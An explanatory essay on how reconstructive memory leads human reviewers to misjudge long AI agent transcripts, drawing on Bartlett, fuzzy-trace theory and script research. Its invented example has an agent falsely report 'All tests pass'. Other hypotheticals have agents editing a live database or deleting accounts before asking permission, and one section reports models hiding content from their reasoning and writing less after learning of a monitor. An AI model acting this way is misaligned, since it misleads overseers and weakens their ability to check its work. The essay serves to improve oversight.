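# How Memory Errors Affect Human Review of Long AI Agent Transcripts

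## What reviewers read, and how memory rebuilds it

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. Most current agents consist of a language model and software that lets the model run commands, edit files, search the web or call other programs. The software records each step in a transcript, which people read to judge whether the agent behaved acceptably. A transcript can run to hundreds of steps, so much of the judgement depends on what the reader remembers.

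Psychologists describe memory as reconstructive, meaning that people recall what they have read by rebuilding it from stored fragments and general knowledge. The general meaning tends to survive, details fade, and knowledge of what usually happens fills the gaps. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, but direct experiments on false memory in people who review agents appear to be lacking. Most claims about reviewers' memories are therefore inferences from experiments on other readers.

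### The parts of a transcript

A transcript is the full record of an agent's run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, reads many of them. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents: the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls, and what the tools return. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the sequence in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. At each step the model writes some text, often with its reasoning, and usually calls a tool. The result or error message goes back to the model and shapes the next step, until the agent decides it has finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost.

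The source of each line in a transcript matters a great deal to a reviewer, meaning anyone who reads all or part of the transcript to judge the agent's behaviour. The software records tool calls and their results as they happen, and this record is the action log. The agent writes the commentary and the final report, which is its closing message about what it did and what resulted. An agent can write that it ran a command when it did not, but a reviewer can check whether the command appears in the action log.

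A short invented run shows the parts together. Customers of an online shop who change their delivery address at checkout receive their discount twice. A developer gives an agent access to the shop's code and asks it to fix the fault, run the tests and save the change. (Tests, here, are small programs that check whether the code still gives the right answers.)

| Step | What the agent does | Part of the transcript |
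|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the project | Action log |
| 2 | Opens the file that calculates prices | Action log |
| 3 | Searches for every use of the discount function and finds four | Action log |
| 4 | Opens the checkout file | Action log |
| 5 | Writes that the code applies the discount in the basket and again after an address change, and that it will remove the second discount | Commentary |
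| 6 | Deletes the second discount from the checkout file | Action log |
| 7 | Opens the file of checkout tests | Action log |
| 8 | Adds a new test for a changed address | Action log |
| 9 | Saves the change to the shared code | Action log |
| 10 | Writes: "I fixed the double discount and added a test for it. All tests pass." | Final report |

The agent never ran the tests. It opened the test file, wrote a new test and saved its work. "All tests pass" is an outcome claim, a statement about a result rather than an action. The test run can be called an unstated typical step because it is normally part of the activity but does not appear in this record. The repair may well be correct, and the tests might pass if run, but the developer asked for a test run, did not get one, and read that it had succeeded.

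### Who reads transcripts, and how much there is to read

With ten steps, a careful reader will probably notice, but people who review agents for a living have far more text to read. Evaluators, who measure what models can do, read transcripts because a score doesn't show how the agent reached it. AISI points out that two agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport progress or take disruptive actions. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that get the same mark for failing a task, although one failed because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of the code. Developers read transcripts to find out why an agent failed or, like the developer in the shop, to decide whether to accept its work.

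Safety teams also read transcripts to audit models before deployment, monitor their behaviour in use, and investigate incidents, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In August 2026 the institute reported an incident of its own, in which agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and now monitors evaluations while they run. In such monitoring, a second language model often does the first reading. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that anything this model detects can then trigger a review by a person.

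The institute's testing produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, and in an early study of cybersecurity tasks AISI found many as long as a novel. Kirgis and colleagues report transcripts ranging from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several agents working at once. At two minutes a page, a forty-page transcript takes eighty minutes to read, and a hundred of them would take more than three working weeks. Few reviewers can read everything once at that rate, let alone reread it.

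### Bartlett's readers

The idea that people rebuild what they remember comes mainly from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who ran his early experiments between 1913 and 1916 and published them in his book *Remembering* in 1932. Wagoner describes them in detail in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. In the most famous one, students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice at their ordinary speed. They wrote it out from memory about fifteen minutes later, and again after longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. In the tale, a young man joins a war party in canoes, learns from the warriors that he is wounded although he feels nothing, and decides that they are ghosts. He goes home, tells his story, and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth.

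Bartlett's readers made the tale more familiar. They turned "hunting seals" into "fishing", and by the second attempt more than half of them had changed "canoes" to "boats". They altered place names and later dropped them. They left out what puzzled them or explained it, so the black thing became the man's breath or his soul. Some knew they were interpreting, but others did not notice, as with the seals. Bartlett compared the tale to a silent film without captions, for which his readers unknowingly wrote their own. Most of the change happened in the first written version, which then set the form of the later ones.

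In another experiment, Bartlett showed twenty people pictures of the faces of five military men for ten seconds each. Half an hour later he asked them about details, including some that the face in question did not have. People sometimes remembered a pipe or a moustache from one face as belonging to another. About twice as often, they added a detail that none of the five faces had.

Later psychologists found these methods loose. Bartlett reported few numbers and no statistics, and he did not press his readers to be accurate. In 1967 Gauld and Stephenson argued that his readers had guessed to make a better story, and they found few errors when they gave their own participants strict instructions to be accurate. But their test was mild. Wagoner notes that the participants reproduced the tale immediately and that Gauld and Stephenson counted only gross departures from the text.

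*Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (Bergman and Roediger, 1999) gave the idea stronger support. Participants studied the same tale and recalled it after fifteen minutes, after a week and, if the researchers could still reach them, after six months. Some were told to be strictly accurate, while others were given looser instructions. The instructions made a difference at fifteen minutes but not a week later. As time passed, people remembered less, and a growing share of what they remembered was distorted. At long delays they also added statements that were not in the tale.

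Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced much of the disagreement between earlier studies to the interval between tests, since recall can improve over several tests given close together. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that Bartlett's findings support the claim that remembering is usually more schematic than people had admitted. Textbooks often credit him with the stronger claim that memory is always wrong, which he did not show. One of his participants recalled two names from the tale ten years after the first test, and late in life Bartlett wrote that literal recall is possible but needs "special constricting conditions".

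We don't know how far any of this applies to an agent's transcript. Bartlett picked the tale because it would seem strange to his readers, whereas a developer has seen hundreds of people edit, test and save code. In a 1959 study that Wagoner recounts, a story about secretaries, with familiar people and actions, survived retelling better than the ghost tale did. Reviewers who know the work should therefore do better overall than Bartlett's readers.

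The remaining errors may be harder to catch, though. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, explain that people more readily mistake false information for something they perceived when it is plausible and fits what they already know, and that they reject blatant inventions. A false memory of the agent running a test just before a save would be very plausible.

### Where a false detail can enter

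Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (turning an experience into a memory), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (bringing it back), and errors can arise at each stage. According to *State-Dependent Memory*, a paper on the neurobiology of amnesia, people leave out some things and add others even during encoding, often through inferences they are not aware of. A reviewer who goes from step 8 of the shop run to step 9 may encode "wrote a test, ran it, saved the change" while reading, so that the memory is inaccurate from the start.

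Verbatim memory holds exact wording, numbers, names and other surface details, such as the four uses of the discount function. Gist memory holds the general meaning, which here is that the agent found a pricing fault and repaired it. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theory that people store these as separate traces and that the verbatim trace fades faster. Psychologists have tested this difference with readers of ordinary text. As the verbatim trace fades, a person relies more on the gist, and the gist of the shop run fits equally well whether or not the agent ran the tests.

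When reviewers recall a run, they rely partly on scripts, which are their knowledge of the usual steps in a familiar activity. The script for a code change is roughly edit, test, save. A script lets a reviewer retell a run without remembering every step, but it can also lead them to include a step that never happened.

The reviewer then has to judge where a remembered item came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. "The tests passed" could come from the action log, the agent's final report, or the reviewer's own inference. In the shop run, it can only have come from the report or from inference, and neither is evidence that a test ran. Otgaar and colleagues also distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to report something that happened, from errors of commission, where a person remembers something that did not happen or remembers an event differently from how it happened.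 Forgetting that an agent deleted a file would be an error of omission. Remembering a test run in the shop transcript would be an error of commission, and would lead the reviewer to judge the agent's work too favourably.

### Why the record does not settle the matter

Unlike a witness to an accident, a reviewer can go back and check what happened, and a record that stays available is probably the best protection a reviewer has against memory errors. Anybody who searches the shop run for a test command will learn within seconds that there is none. But the reviewer has to think of searching, and one who already seems to remember the tests running has little reason to.

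Reviewers also rely on memory while they read. Suppose that at step 40 of a long run, the agent finds that it is connected to the shop's live customer database, not a practice copy. At step 300, it empties a table. Step 300 looks like ordinary tidying up unless the reader remembers step 40, and a reader who has forgotten step 40 doesn't know there is anything to look up.

A reviewer who fills in a verdict form after reading forty pages can check every answer against the log, but will probably check only the ones they doubt and give the rest from memory. Answers based on confident false memories are therefore among the least likely to be checked.

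Comparing runs strains memory differently. Twenty attempts at the same task contain much the same files, commands and mistakes, so a reviewer can misremember a detail from one attempt as part of another, as Bartlett's participants did with the pipes and moustaches. By their first test, 35% of his participants had also confused the order of the faces, although he had shown them only five.

Even a full second reading may help less than one would expect. In 1955 Kay had participants reproduce a passage and then hear the original again, over repeated sessions. Wagoner reports that each new version still resembled the participant's own first one. *When further learning fails* (Fritz, Morris and colleagues, 2000) repeated and extended the work and found very little further learning after the first attempt at recall. A reviewer's first account of a run may be similarly hard to change. These participants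 recalled the passage without the text in front of them, so the result is a reason not to rely on memory after rereading a transcript, but not a reason to avoid checking a particular claim with the log open.

### When the agent writes down less of its reasoning

Reviewers have to infer less when the agent explains more. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because overseers can check the reasoning for intent to misbehave. Kirgis and colleagues also find the reasoning especially valuable to people reading logs, because it often reveals intent before any action does.

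That source is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some have weakened faster than the institute's researchers anticipated.

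According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had solved this way would take about six. Both numbers are estimates of how hard the problems were, not how long the models took.

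Recent models also did better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

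These tests measured models, not what human readers do with a thinner transcript, but the shop run suggests what could happen. If the agent had written between steps 8 and 9 that the test program would not start and that it would save the change anyway, the reviewer could have read this directly. Without that sentence, the transcript goes straight from the new test to the save, and the reviewer has to supply the connection, as Bartlett's readers did with their captions. A reviewer who writes code would most likely assume that the agent ran the test and it passed.

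## How readers keep the meaning and lose the details

People lose the wording of what they hear within seconds. In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played 96 people 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard a test sentence that either repeated a sentence from the passage or changed it slightly. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, such as from active to passive. When the test sentence came straight after the original, the listeners did well with every kind of change. After another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage (80 syllables is about fifty words), they noticed changes of form hardly better than chance, but still did well with changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people remember the form of a sentence only until they have understood it, and then store the meaning.

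Forgetting the exact wording usually does a reader no harm, but a transcript contains many strings where a small difference has large consequences. For example, the folders "shop-dev" and "shop" differ by four characters, and one of them might hold the live shop.

### Two traces of the same event

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd explain such results with fuzzy-trace theory, the source of the distinction between verbatim and gist traces. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, explain that people store both traces in parallel and retrieve them separately.

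The two traces favour opposite answers when a person judges a false but plausible item. Suppose someone has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow", and a researcher asks whether "maple" was there too. The gist, "some trees", fits "maple" and favours a false yes. A verbatim memory of the three words favours a correct no, and psychologists call rejecting an item this way "recollection rejection". If the researcher asks about "oak", both traces favour yes, so a correct yes doesn't show which one the person used. Similarly, a reviewer who correctly says that the agent edited the checkout file may remember the line in the transcript, or may just find the edit plausible.

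Researchers separate recollection from familiarity with a test called conjoint recognition. One group is told to accept only items they studied, a second to accept only new items that resemble studied ones, and a third to accept both. Suppose people studied "pine" and are then shown "maple". Someone who recollects "pine" will say no under the first instruction and yes under the second, while someone who only finds "maple" familiar will say yes under both. Researchers use the differences between the groups to estimate how often each process occurs.

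The first instruction is the closest to what a reviewer does. Under it, the probability of accepting a true item is

p(true) = I + (1 − I)(1 − E)Sₜ + (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − Sₜ)b

and the probability of accepting a related false item is

p(false) = (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)Sᵣ + (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − Sᵣ)b

Suppose a reviewer of the shop run has to judge two statements from memory. The true one is that the agent deleted the second discount from the checkout file, and the false one is that the agent deleted it from the basket file. The values below are invented. Only I and R change between the columns, to show the effect of fading verbatim memory alone.

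| Symbol | Probability that... | Soon after reading | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the true item brings back the verbatim trace of itself | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | failing that, the true item brings back the trace of a related item, and the person wrongly rejects it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sₜ | failing both, the true item feels familiar because it fits the gist | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | the false item brings back the verbatim trace of the related true item, and the person rejects it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
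| P | failing that, the false item produces a vivid but illusory memory of having seen it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sᵣ | failing both, the false item feels familiar because it fits the gist | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b | when nothing comes to mind, the person says yes anyway | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Soon after reading, the reviewer accepts the true statement with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.80, and the false statement with probability (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.28. With the later values, these probabilities become about 0.60 and 0.51, so the reviewer still recognises most true statements but can barely tell them from false ones. Losing the verbatim trace makes all three routes to accepting the false statement more likely, because every term of the second equation contains (1 − R).

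To check the model, Liu and Brainerd pooled 176 experimental conditions from 26 articles that used a shorter version of the test, in which participants label each item as old, similar or new. The verbatim and gist measures behaved as separate processes, as the theory requires. But when they looked at individual participants in two of the data sets, the two gist measures were not reliably related in one, and the verbatim measures were not reliably related in the other. Liu and Brainerd think the materials may explain this, since one experiment used words with similar spelling and the other used pictures related in meaning.

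### What happens as time passes

In an experiment with 190 Spanish students, the pattern in the worked example developed within half a minute. Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, used a common type of word list in which every word is associated with one missing word. The students might see "branch", "pine", "squirrel", "forest" and "leaves", but not "tree". When tested immediately, they recognised 94% of the words they had seen and wrongly chose the missing word 12% of the time. After 27 seconds of matching numbers on a screen, they recognised 81% and wrongly chose the missing word 26% of the time. They hardly ever chose unrelated words. The students made these errors even though the researchers had warned them that related words would appear and told them not to be misled, so telling reviewers to be careful may not help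 much either.

Campoy and colleagues note, however, that in most recognition studies with delays of two or seven days, false recognition fell about as much as true recognition. They know of no such study that properly corrected for bias and found a rise in false recognition. The gist fades too, so my example's fixed gist values suit a short delay better than a week.

According to a rival explanation, activation-monitoring theory, each word on the list activates the missing word in the person's mind, and the person later fails to work out where the activation came from. Campoy and colleagues prefer fuzzy-trace theory here because activation-monitoring theory needs extra assumptions to explain why time affects true and false memories differently, but they point out that both theories could be correct.

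### False memories that feel vivid

Some false memories include the experience of having seen or heard the item. For example, a person who has studied a list of musical words without "music" in it may remember hearing "music", and even that it was the second word. Brainerd et al. (2001), in *Conjoint recognition and phantom recollection*, call this experience phantom recollection and tested a way to measure it from people's answers, without asking them to describe it. Phantom recollection is P in the second equation.

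Phantom recollection is common in word-list experiments. *The role of phantom recollection in false recall* (Marche and Brainerd, 2012) states that it accompanies 60–70% of false recognitions of the missing word. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* (Abadie and Rousselle, 2023) cites one of the 2001 experiments, in which the rate was 75%, compared with 24% for a vaguer sense of familiarity. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, which tested people seconds after they studied lists of eight words, phantom recollection accounted for half of young adults' false memories but only 16% of children's. The rate also depends on the material. In two earlier experiments with four-word lists, participants reported recollecting something distinctive for 36% and 25% of their false recognitions.

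Phantom recollection is most likely when a person has studied many items with a shared meaning and the false item closely matches that meaning. Marche and Brainerd also found high levels of it when participants produced the words themselves, without being shown the false item. That task is closer to a reviewer writing an account of a run.

A long transcript could meet these conditions. Suppose an agent opens thirty settings files in a practice copy of the shop and then one in the live shop. The thirty similar lines give the reviewer a strong gist, "it worked in the practice copy", which closely matches a form's question about whether the agent stayed there. The reviewer might seem to remember seeing the practice folder's name on the last file too. This is an inference from studies of word lists, so the rates above are not estimates for reviewers.

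### Scoring gist and detail separately

Stories are somewhat closer to transcripts than word lists are. In *Evidence for a visual bias when recalling complex narratives* (2021), Scheurich, Palmer and colleagues showed 40 people six videos, each three to five minutes long, in which an actress described an everyday event. Each story had 56 details. About twenty minutes after the last video, participants retold the stories aloud, and a rater scored each detail for gist, verbatim memory and false recollection. Verbatim memory meant recalling the specific content correctly, including whether the narrator had seen or heard something, but not necessarily in her exact words.

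In one story, the narrator hears a neighbour start his lawn mower. Participants got credit for the gist alone if they said that somebody was working on their lawn, and for both gist and verbatim memory if they said that the narrator heard him mowing. If they said that she saw him mowing, they had the gist right but a false recollection of the detail. Participants remembered visual details best, and when they misremembered which sense was involved, they tended to recall what the narrator had heard as something she had seen. A second study, with 33 people who only heard the stories, had similar results.

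Both studies found few false recollections. But the raters did not score recalled details that appeared nowhere in the story, so the low count doesn't measure how often people invented things.

The same scoring would work for an agent's run. A reviewer who recalls that the agent removed a duplicate discount has the gist of step 6. A reviewer who also names the checkout file would earn credit for verbatim memory, while one who names the basket file instead would be marked as having a false recollection. If reviewers were scored only on whether they "understood the run", all three answers would get about the same mark.

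### Longer texts leave coarser memories

As a text gets longer, people summarise more of it. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023) tested about 200 people on each of eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses. Half retold the story, and half tried to distinguish its clauses from plausible fakes. Some participants who retold the longest story condensed several clauses into one. People best recalled the clauses closest in meaning to the whole story, although this relation was weaker in longer stories. If the same is true of transcripts, reviewers are less likely to recall a line that has little to do with the task, such as a change to somebody's access rights.

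People were much better at recognising details than at recalling them. They recognised the clauses that hardly anyone recalled almost as often as the ones most people recalled, with a difference of less than 15 percentage points. A reviewer may therefore recognise a line they would leave out of their own account, which is a reason to ask reviewers specific questions as well as for their overall impression.

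Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, modeled this compression mathematically and compared the model with people's recall of 11 stories of up to 194 clauses. The model treats a remembered story as a tree, with the whole story at the top and finer points on each level below. Each point splits into at most four, and a person retelling the story can reach only the fourth level, counting the whole story as the first, because working memory (what someone can keep in mind at once) holds about four items. In the model, an account can therefore contain at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 clauses, however long the story is. The model's predictions came close to how long people's accounts were and how much of the story each recalled clause covered.

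The participants' accounts covered about half of each story's clauses. If the same held for a transcript of 2,000 clauses, an account of at most 64 clauses would have to cover 1,000 of them, or more than fifteen per recalled clause on average. Such a transcript is far longer than the stories Zhong and colleagues tested. They also relied on a language model to match recalled clauses to the story, and human judges disagreed on this task too when the clauses were abstract. I would trust the general trend, that each recalled clause covers more as the text gets longer, more than the figure of fifteen.

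### Different runs with the same gist

The gist of the shop run is that the agent found a double discount, removed it and added a test. Many different runs fit that description. Each row below gives two invented versions of one detail.

| Detail | First version | Second version | Consequence of the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | The agent edits the developer's copy of the shop | The agent edits the live shop | Customers get the change before anyone has checked it |
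| Threshold | The new test fails if the price is wrong by a penny | The new test fails only if the price is wrong by more than £20 | The double discount could return on most orders without failing the test |
| Scope | The agent removes one of the four uses of the discount function | The agent removes two of the four | Some customers lose their discount altogether |
| Negation | The agent writes that the refund page does not use the checkout total | The agent writes that it does | The repair may also change refunds |

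Each of these changes alters the meaning of a sentence, and Sachs's listeners were good at noticing such changes 160 syllables later. But a reviewer may have to remember the line for hundreds of steps. By then they may remember only the gist of the whole run, which is the same for both versions of the line.

Reviewers may form different gists of the same run depending on what they already know. Someone who knows that a certain folder holds the live shop may mainly remember that the agent edited the live shop. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) distinguish three kinds of memory for a text: its wording, its meaning, and the situation it describes, which readers build partly from what they already know. With texts of 150 to 200 words, the three faded at different rates over four days. In a second experiment, readers who knew little about the subject judged test sentences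 quickly, using wording and meaning. Experts also used their understanding of the situation and took longer.

Expertise can also lead to memory errors. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023) describes an experiment in which children heard a story about a class trip to a zoo. Nine-year-olds, who could group the animals into categories such as predators, were more likely than four-year-olds to report animals from those categories that were not in the story. An experienced reviewer who groups a dozen commands as "cleaning up temporary files" might likewise remember a deletion that never happened, or forget that one of the deleted files was not temporary.

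## How expected steps come to be remembered as real

People largely agree about which steps a familiar activity has. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked students to list what people generally do in a routine situation, such as visiting a doctor. The 33 students who wrote about restaurants mentioned 730 actions, and only four were listed by just one student.

Shared scripts like this let writers leave things out. If a story says a man ordered lasagna, paid and left, readers assume he ate the lasagna. Bower and colleagues wanted to know whether readers would later remember reading these assumed details. A reviewer might similarly remember the agent running a test that it skipped.

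### Visits to the doctor and the dentist

In one experiment, 18 students each read 18 stories of about eight lines. The stories came from nine scripts, each with three versions. The script for seeing a health professional, for example, had versions about a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. Each version mentioned only some of the script's twenty or so usual steps. In the doctor story, John checks in with the receptionist, but the story doesn't mention anyone taking his blood pressure. The dentist story includes a hygienist X-raying Bill's teeth but leaves out his check-in. Each student read one version of some scripts, two of others and all three of the rest. Twenty minutes later, the students were given the titles and wrote down each story as close to word for word as they could.

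In another experiment, 45 students read the same stories and spent half an hour on a different task. They then rated statements from 1 (very sure they had not read them) to 7 (very sure they had). Some statements were plausible but false, and typically named the wrong person or place for an action.

| Versions of the script read | Stated steps recalled per story | Unstated typical steps recalled per story | Rating of stated steps | Rating of unstated typical steps | Rating of false statements |
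|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.26 | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 1.16 | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

After reading one story of a kind, the students gave typical steps that weren't in it an average rating near 4, the middle of the scale, which means they were unsure whether they had read them. After two or three stories of the same kind, they leaned towards thinking they had. They could tell that they hadn't read the false statements, so they were not simply saying yes to anything plausible.

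Some of the rise must come from students mixing up the stories, as when a student remembers Bill checking in because John did. But ratings also rose for steps that none of the stories had mentioned, from 3.49 after one version to 4.75 after two or three. They rose even when a step shared only its role with a step in another story. Students who had read about the hygienist's X-rays were more inclined to believe that a nurse had checked John's blood pressure, since an assistant does both before the main appointment. The average rating for such steps rose from 2.73 to 4.73. Bower and colleagues had not balanced their materials for these finer comparisons, so the exact figures are less certain than those in the table.

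A developer who reviews five coding runs in a morning reads five versions of the same sequence of steps. If the agent ran the tests in the first four, the developer will probably find it harder to remember that it did not run them in the fifth. Professional auditors face a similar risk of confusing one client with another.

Students also replaced several steps with one general description. If a story said that a woman took out the coffee pot, filled it and put it on the stove, a student might write that she heated some water. In the shop run, the agent opened the test file in step 7 and added a test in step 8. A reviewer could shorten these steps to "tested the fix". Anyone who read that note later, including the reviewer, would think the test had run.

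In a small pilot study in the same paper, readers made fewer false recognitions when a story mentioned two steps from a scene than when it mentioned one. Bower and colleagues had expected more, because two steps should bring the scene to mind more strongly. Perhaps a fuller description makes a missing step easier to notice. If so, detailed logs might be safer than sparse ones, at least for people who read all the details. The paper gives no figures for this study.

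### Where the false step comes from

Bower and colleagues compared two explanations. In the full-copy model, a reader fills in the whole script while reading and marks each step as stated by the text or supplied by the reader. As the marks fade, the reader can no longer tell which steps the text stated. This explains false recognition after a single story. It doesn't explain why reading a story about a visit to the dentist changes what people remember of a story about a visit to the doctor, because in this model the reader stores each story as a separate copy.

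The partial-copy model does explain it. In this model, the reader stores only the stated steps as part of the story. Reading the story also activates the general script, strongly for the steps the story mentions and weakly for the rest. Activation from different stories adds up, with no record of which story it came from.

Suppose that somebody asks a reviewer whether the agent in the shop run ran the tests. According to the partial-copy model, the reviewer would answer as follows:

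1. The reviewer searches their memory of this particular run. A match would produce a quick and confident yes, but there is nothing to match.
2. The reviewer checks whether the step belongs to the script for a code change. If it did not, they would confidently say no. Running the tests does belong to it.
3. The reviewer judges how active that step is. After a morning of reading runs that included tests, it is very active, so they say yes, though with less confidence than a real memory would give them.

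Bower and colleagues tentatively preferred this model, though they admitted that it was complicated. The choice of model affects how much note-taking can help reviewers. If readers fill in the missing step as they read, even notes made during reading may contain it. If they fill it in when somebody asks, a reviewer who reaches the save and notes right then whether the test was run would be much better protected.

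Arthur Graesser and his colleagues proposed a related account in 1979, the "script pointer plus tag" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a memory of an episode contains a pointer to the general script, which stands in for all the typical actions, and a tag for each unusual one. A reviewer's memory of the shop run might consist of a pointer to "ordinary code change" plus a tag for anything odd. To recall a typical step, the reviewer would follow the pointer to the script and find the step there, whether or not the agent had taken it.

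The hypothesis predicts that people will be poor at telling which typical actions they had read about, and better at this with unusual actions. Graesser's group found this pattern. Bower's results seem to conflict with a strict form of the hypothesis, in which people keep nothing specific about typical actions. His students rated typical steps about a point and a half higher when the story had stated them, at least after one version.

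### Why unusual actions are easier to remember

In their last experiment, Bower and colleagues added unexpected interruptions to six stories about routine activities, each 22 to 26 sentences long. Twenty-four students read the stories, spent about ten minutes on another task, and then wrote down what they remembered. They recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine steps and 32% of the irrelevant remarks, such as a comment about the typeface on a menu.

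Students recalled some types of interruption better than others. They recalled 60% of obstacles, where something stops the person from continuing, such as a menu in a language they can't read. They recalled 56% of distractions, which give the person a new and more urgent goal, as when a waiter spills soup on a customer. They recalled only 42% of errors, where a step has the wrong result, such as a waitress bringing a hot dog instead of a hamburger, and this was not reliably better than their recall of routine steps. Bower and colleagues note that the errors in their stories were minor and did not hold anything up, and they were unsure whether these differences would hold with other stories.

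They suggest that people remember interruptions well because an unexpected event attracts attention and seems to be the point of the story. The script also interferes less with these memories, because it doesn't include events like soup staining a shirt. The advantage may depend on how people are tested, though. In a 1981 study, Smith and Graesser found that after longer delays, people came to recall typical actions better than unusual ones, since they could work out the typical ones from the script. In recognition tests, people remained better at judging the unusual ones.

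Reviewers should therefore remember an agent that loses its network connection and spends thirty steps trying to get it back. The missing test in the shop run is also unusual, but an omitted step has no line of its own in the log to attract attention or leave a tag. To catch it, the reviewer has to notice that step 9 came too soon.

Reading times suggest that skipped steps disturb readers little. Bower and colleagues timed 54 students as they read stories one sentence at a time. The students took an average of 2.60 seconds to read a sentence when the previous one described the step just before it in the script, 2.73 seconds when the story had skipped one step, and 2.68 seconds when it had skipped two. The time after two skipped steps was not reliably slower than the time with no gap. Stories often skip steps, so readers have good reason not to stop at each omission. A reviewer who reads a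 log the same way would barely pause between step 8 and step 9.

### Steps that move back to their usual place

Scripts also affect how people remember the order of events. Bower and colleagues gave 12 students decks of 12 cards, each describing one step in an activity. For activities with a usual order, such as going to the cinema, the researchers moved at most four cards out of place. Later, the students tried to put the shuffled cards back into the order they had studied.

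Participants put 50% of the steps presented in their usual place in exactly the right position, but only 18% of the steps presented out of place. For activities with no usual order, such as the acts in a circus, they put 30% in exactly the right position. On average, they moved the out-of-place steps about 48% of the way back to their usual positions.

An earlier attempt in which every card was out of place showed no such drift. The students remembered that the steps were mixed up and tried to reproduce a mixed-up order. A reviewer may likewise remember that a chaotic run was chaotic. The danger is greater when a run is orderly except for one step. Suppose an agent deletes a set of old customer accounts at step 60 and asks the shop's manager for permission at step 64. The script puts permission first, and a reviewer who remembers both steps may remember them in that order. The experiment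 was small and used short lists, but this mistake would make a serious violation look like acceptable behaviour.

### The kick that nobody saw

General knowledge of an activity was enough to produce a false memory in the script experiments, but in event completion the false memory depends on what comes afterwards. In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed people videos, each about half a minute long, of somebody kicking, throwing or hitting an object. In half of the videos, they cut out the moment of contact or release, which lasted about 11 frames, or a little over a third of a second.

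One group then saw the object fly away, which implied the missing moment. A second group saw something irrelevant, such as a person walking. A third saw the first group's footage with its segments in reverse order. Everyone then looked at still pictures and judged whether each had appeared in the video.

When the ending implied the contact, people wrongly said they had seen it 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the irrelevant ending and 47% for the reordered video. In a second experiment with new videos, the rates were lower but the gap was similar, at 55% compared with 28% and 27%. The false memories formed quickly. When the contact picture came first in the test, about one second after the video, people who had seen the object fly away wrongly said they had seen the contact 78% of the time in the first experiment and 80% in the second.

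These participants did not know that anything was missing, so they might have inferred the kick during the test. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, removed that possibility by telling people exactly what to look for. They used footage of a Swiss football match and cut four frames, or 160 milliseconds, from half of the clips. Sixty-four students had to detect whether each clip showed the moment of contact. In one part of the experiment they pressed a key as soon as they saw it, and in another they answered after the clip. In both parts, they more often reported a contact that was not there if the next shot showed the ball in flight than if it showed something unrelated.

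The students also rated their confidence when they answered after the clip. They were less confident when the ending matched than when it was unrelated, and less confident when the contact was missing. But their confidence showed no additional drop for clips that combined a missing contact with a matching ending, the combination that produced the extra errors.

People seem to have inferred the kick afterwards from the flight of the ball, rather than predicted it from the player's run-up. Papenmeier and colleagues tested this by keeping the run-up and replacing the second shot of each clip with a plain white screen. If people were predicting the kick, errors should still have increased, but they increased only when people saw the matching outcome. The effect also appeared when clips with matching and unrelated endings came in random order, so it did not depend on people getting used to one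 kind of ending.

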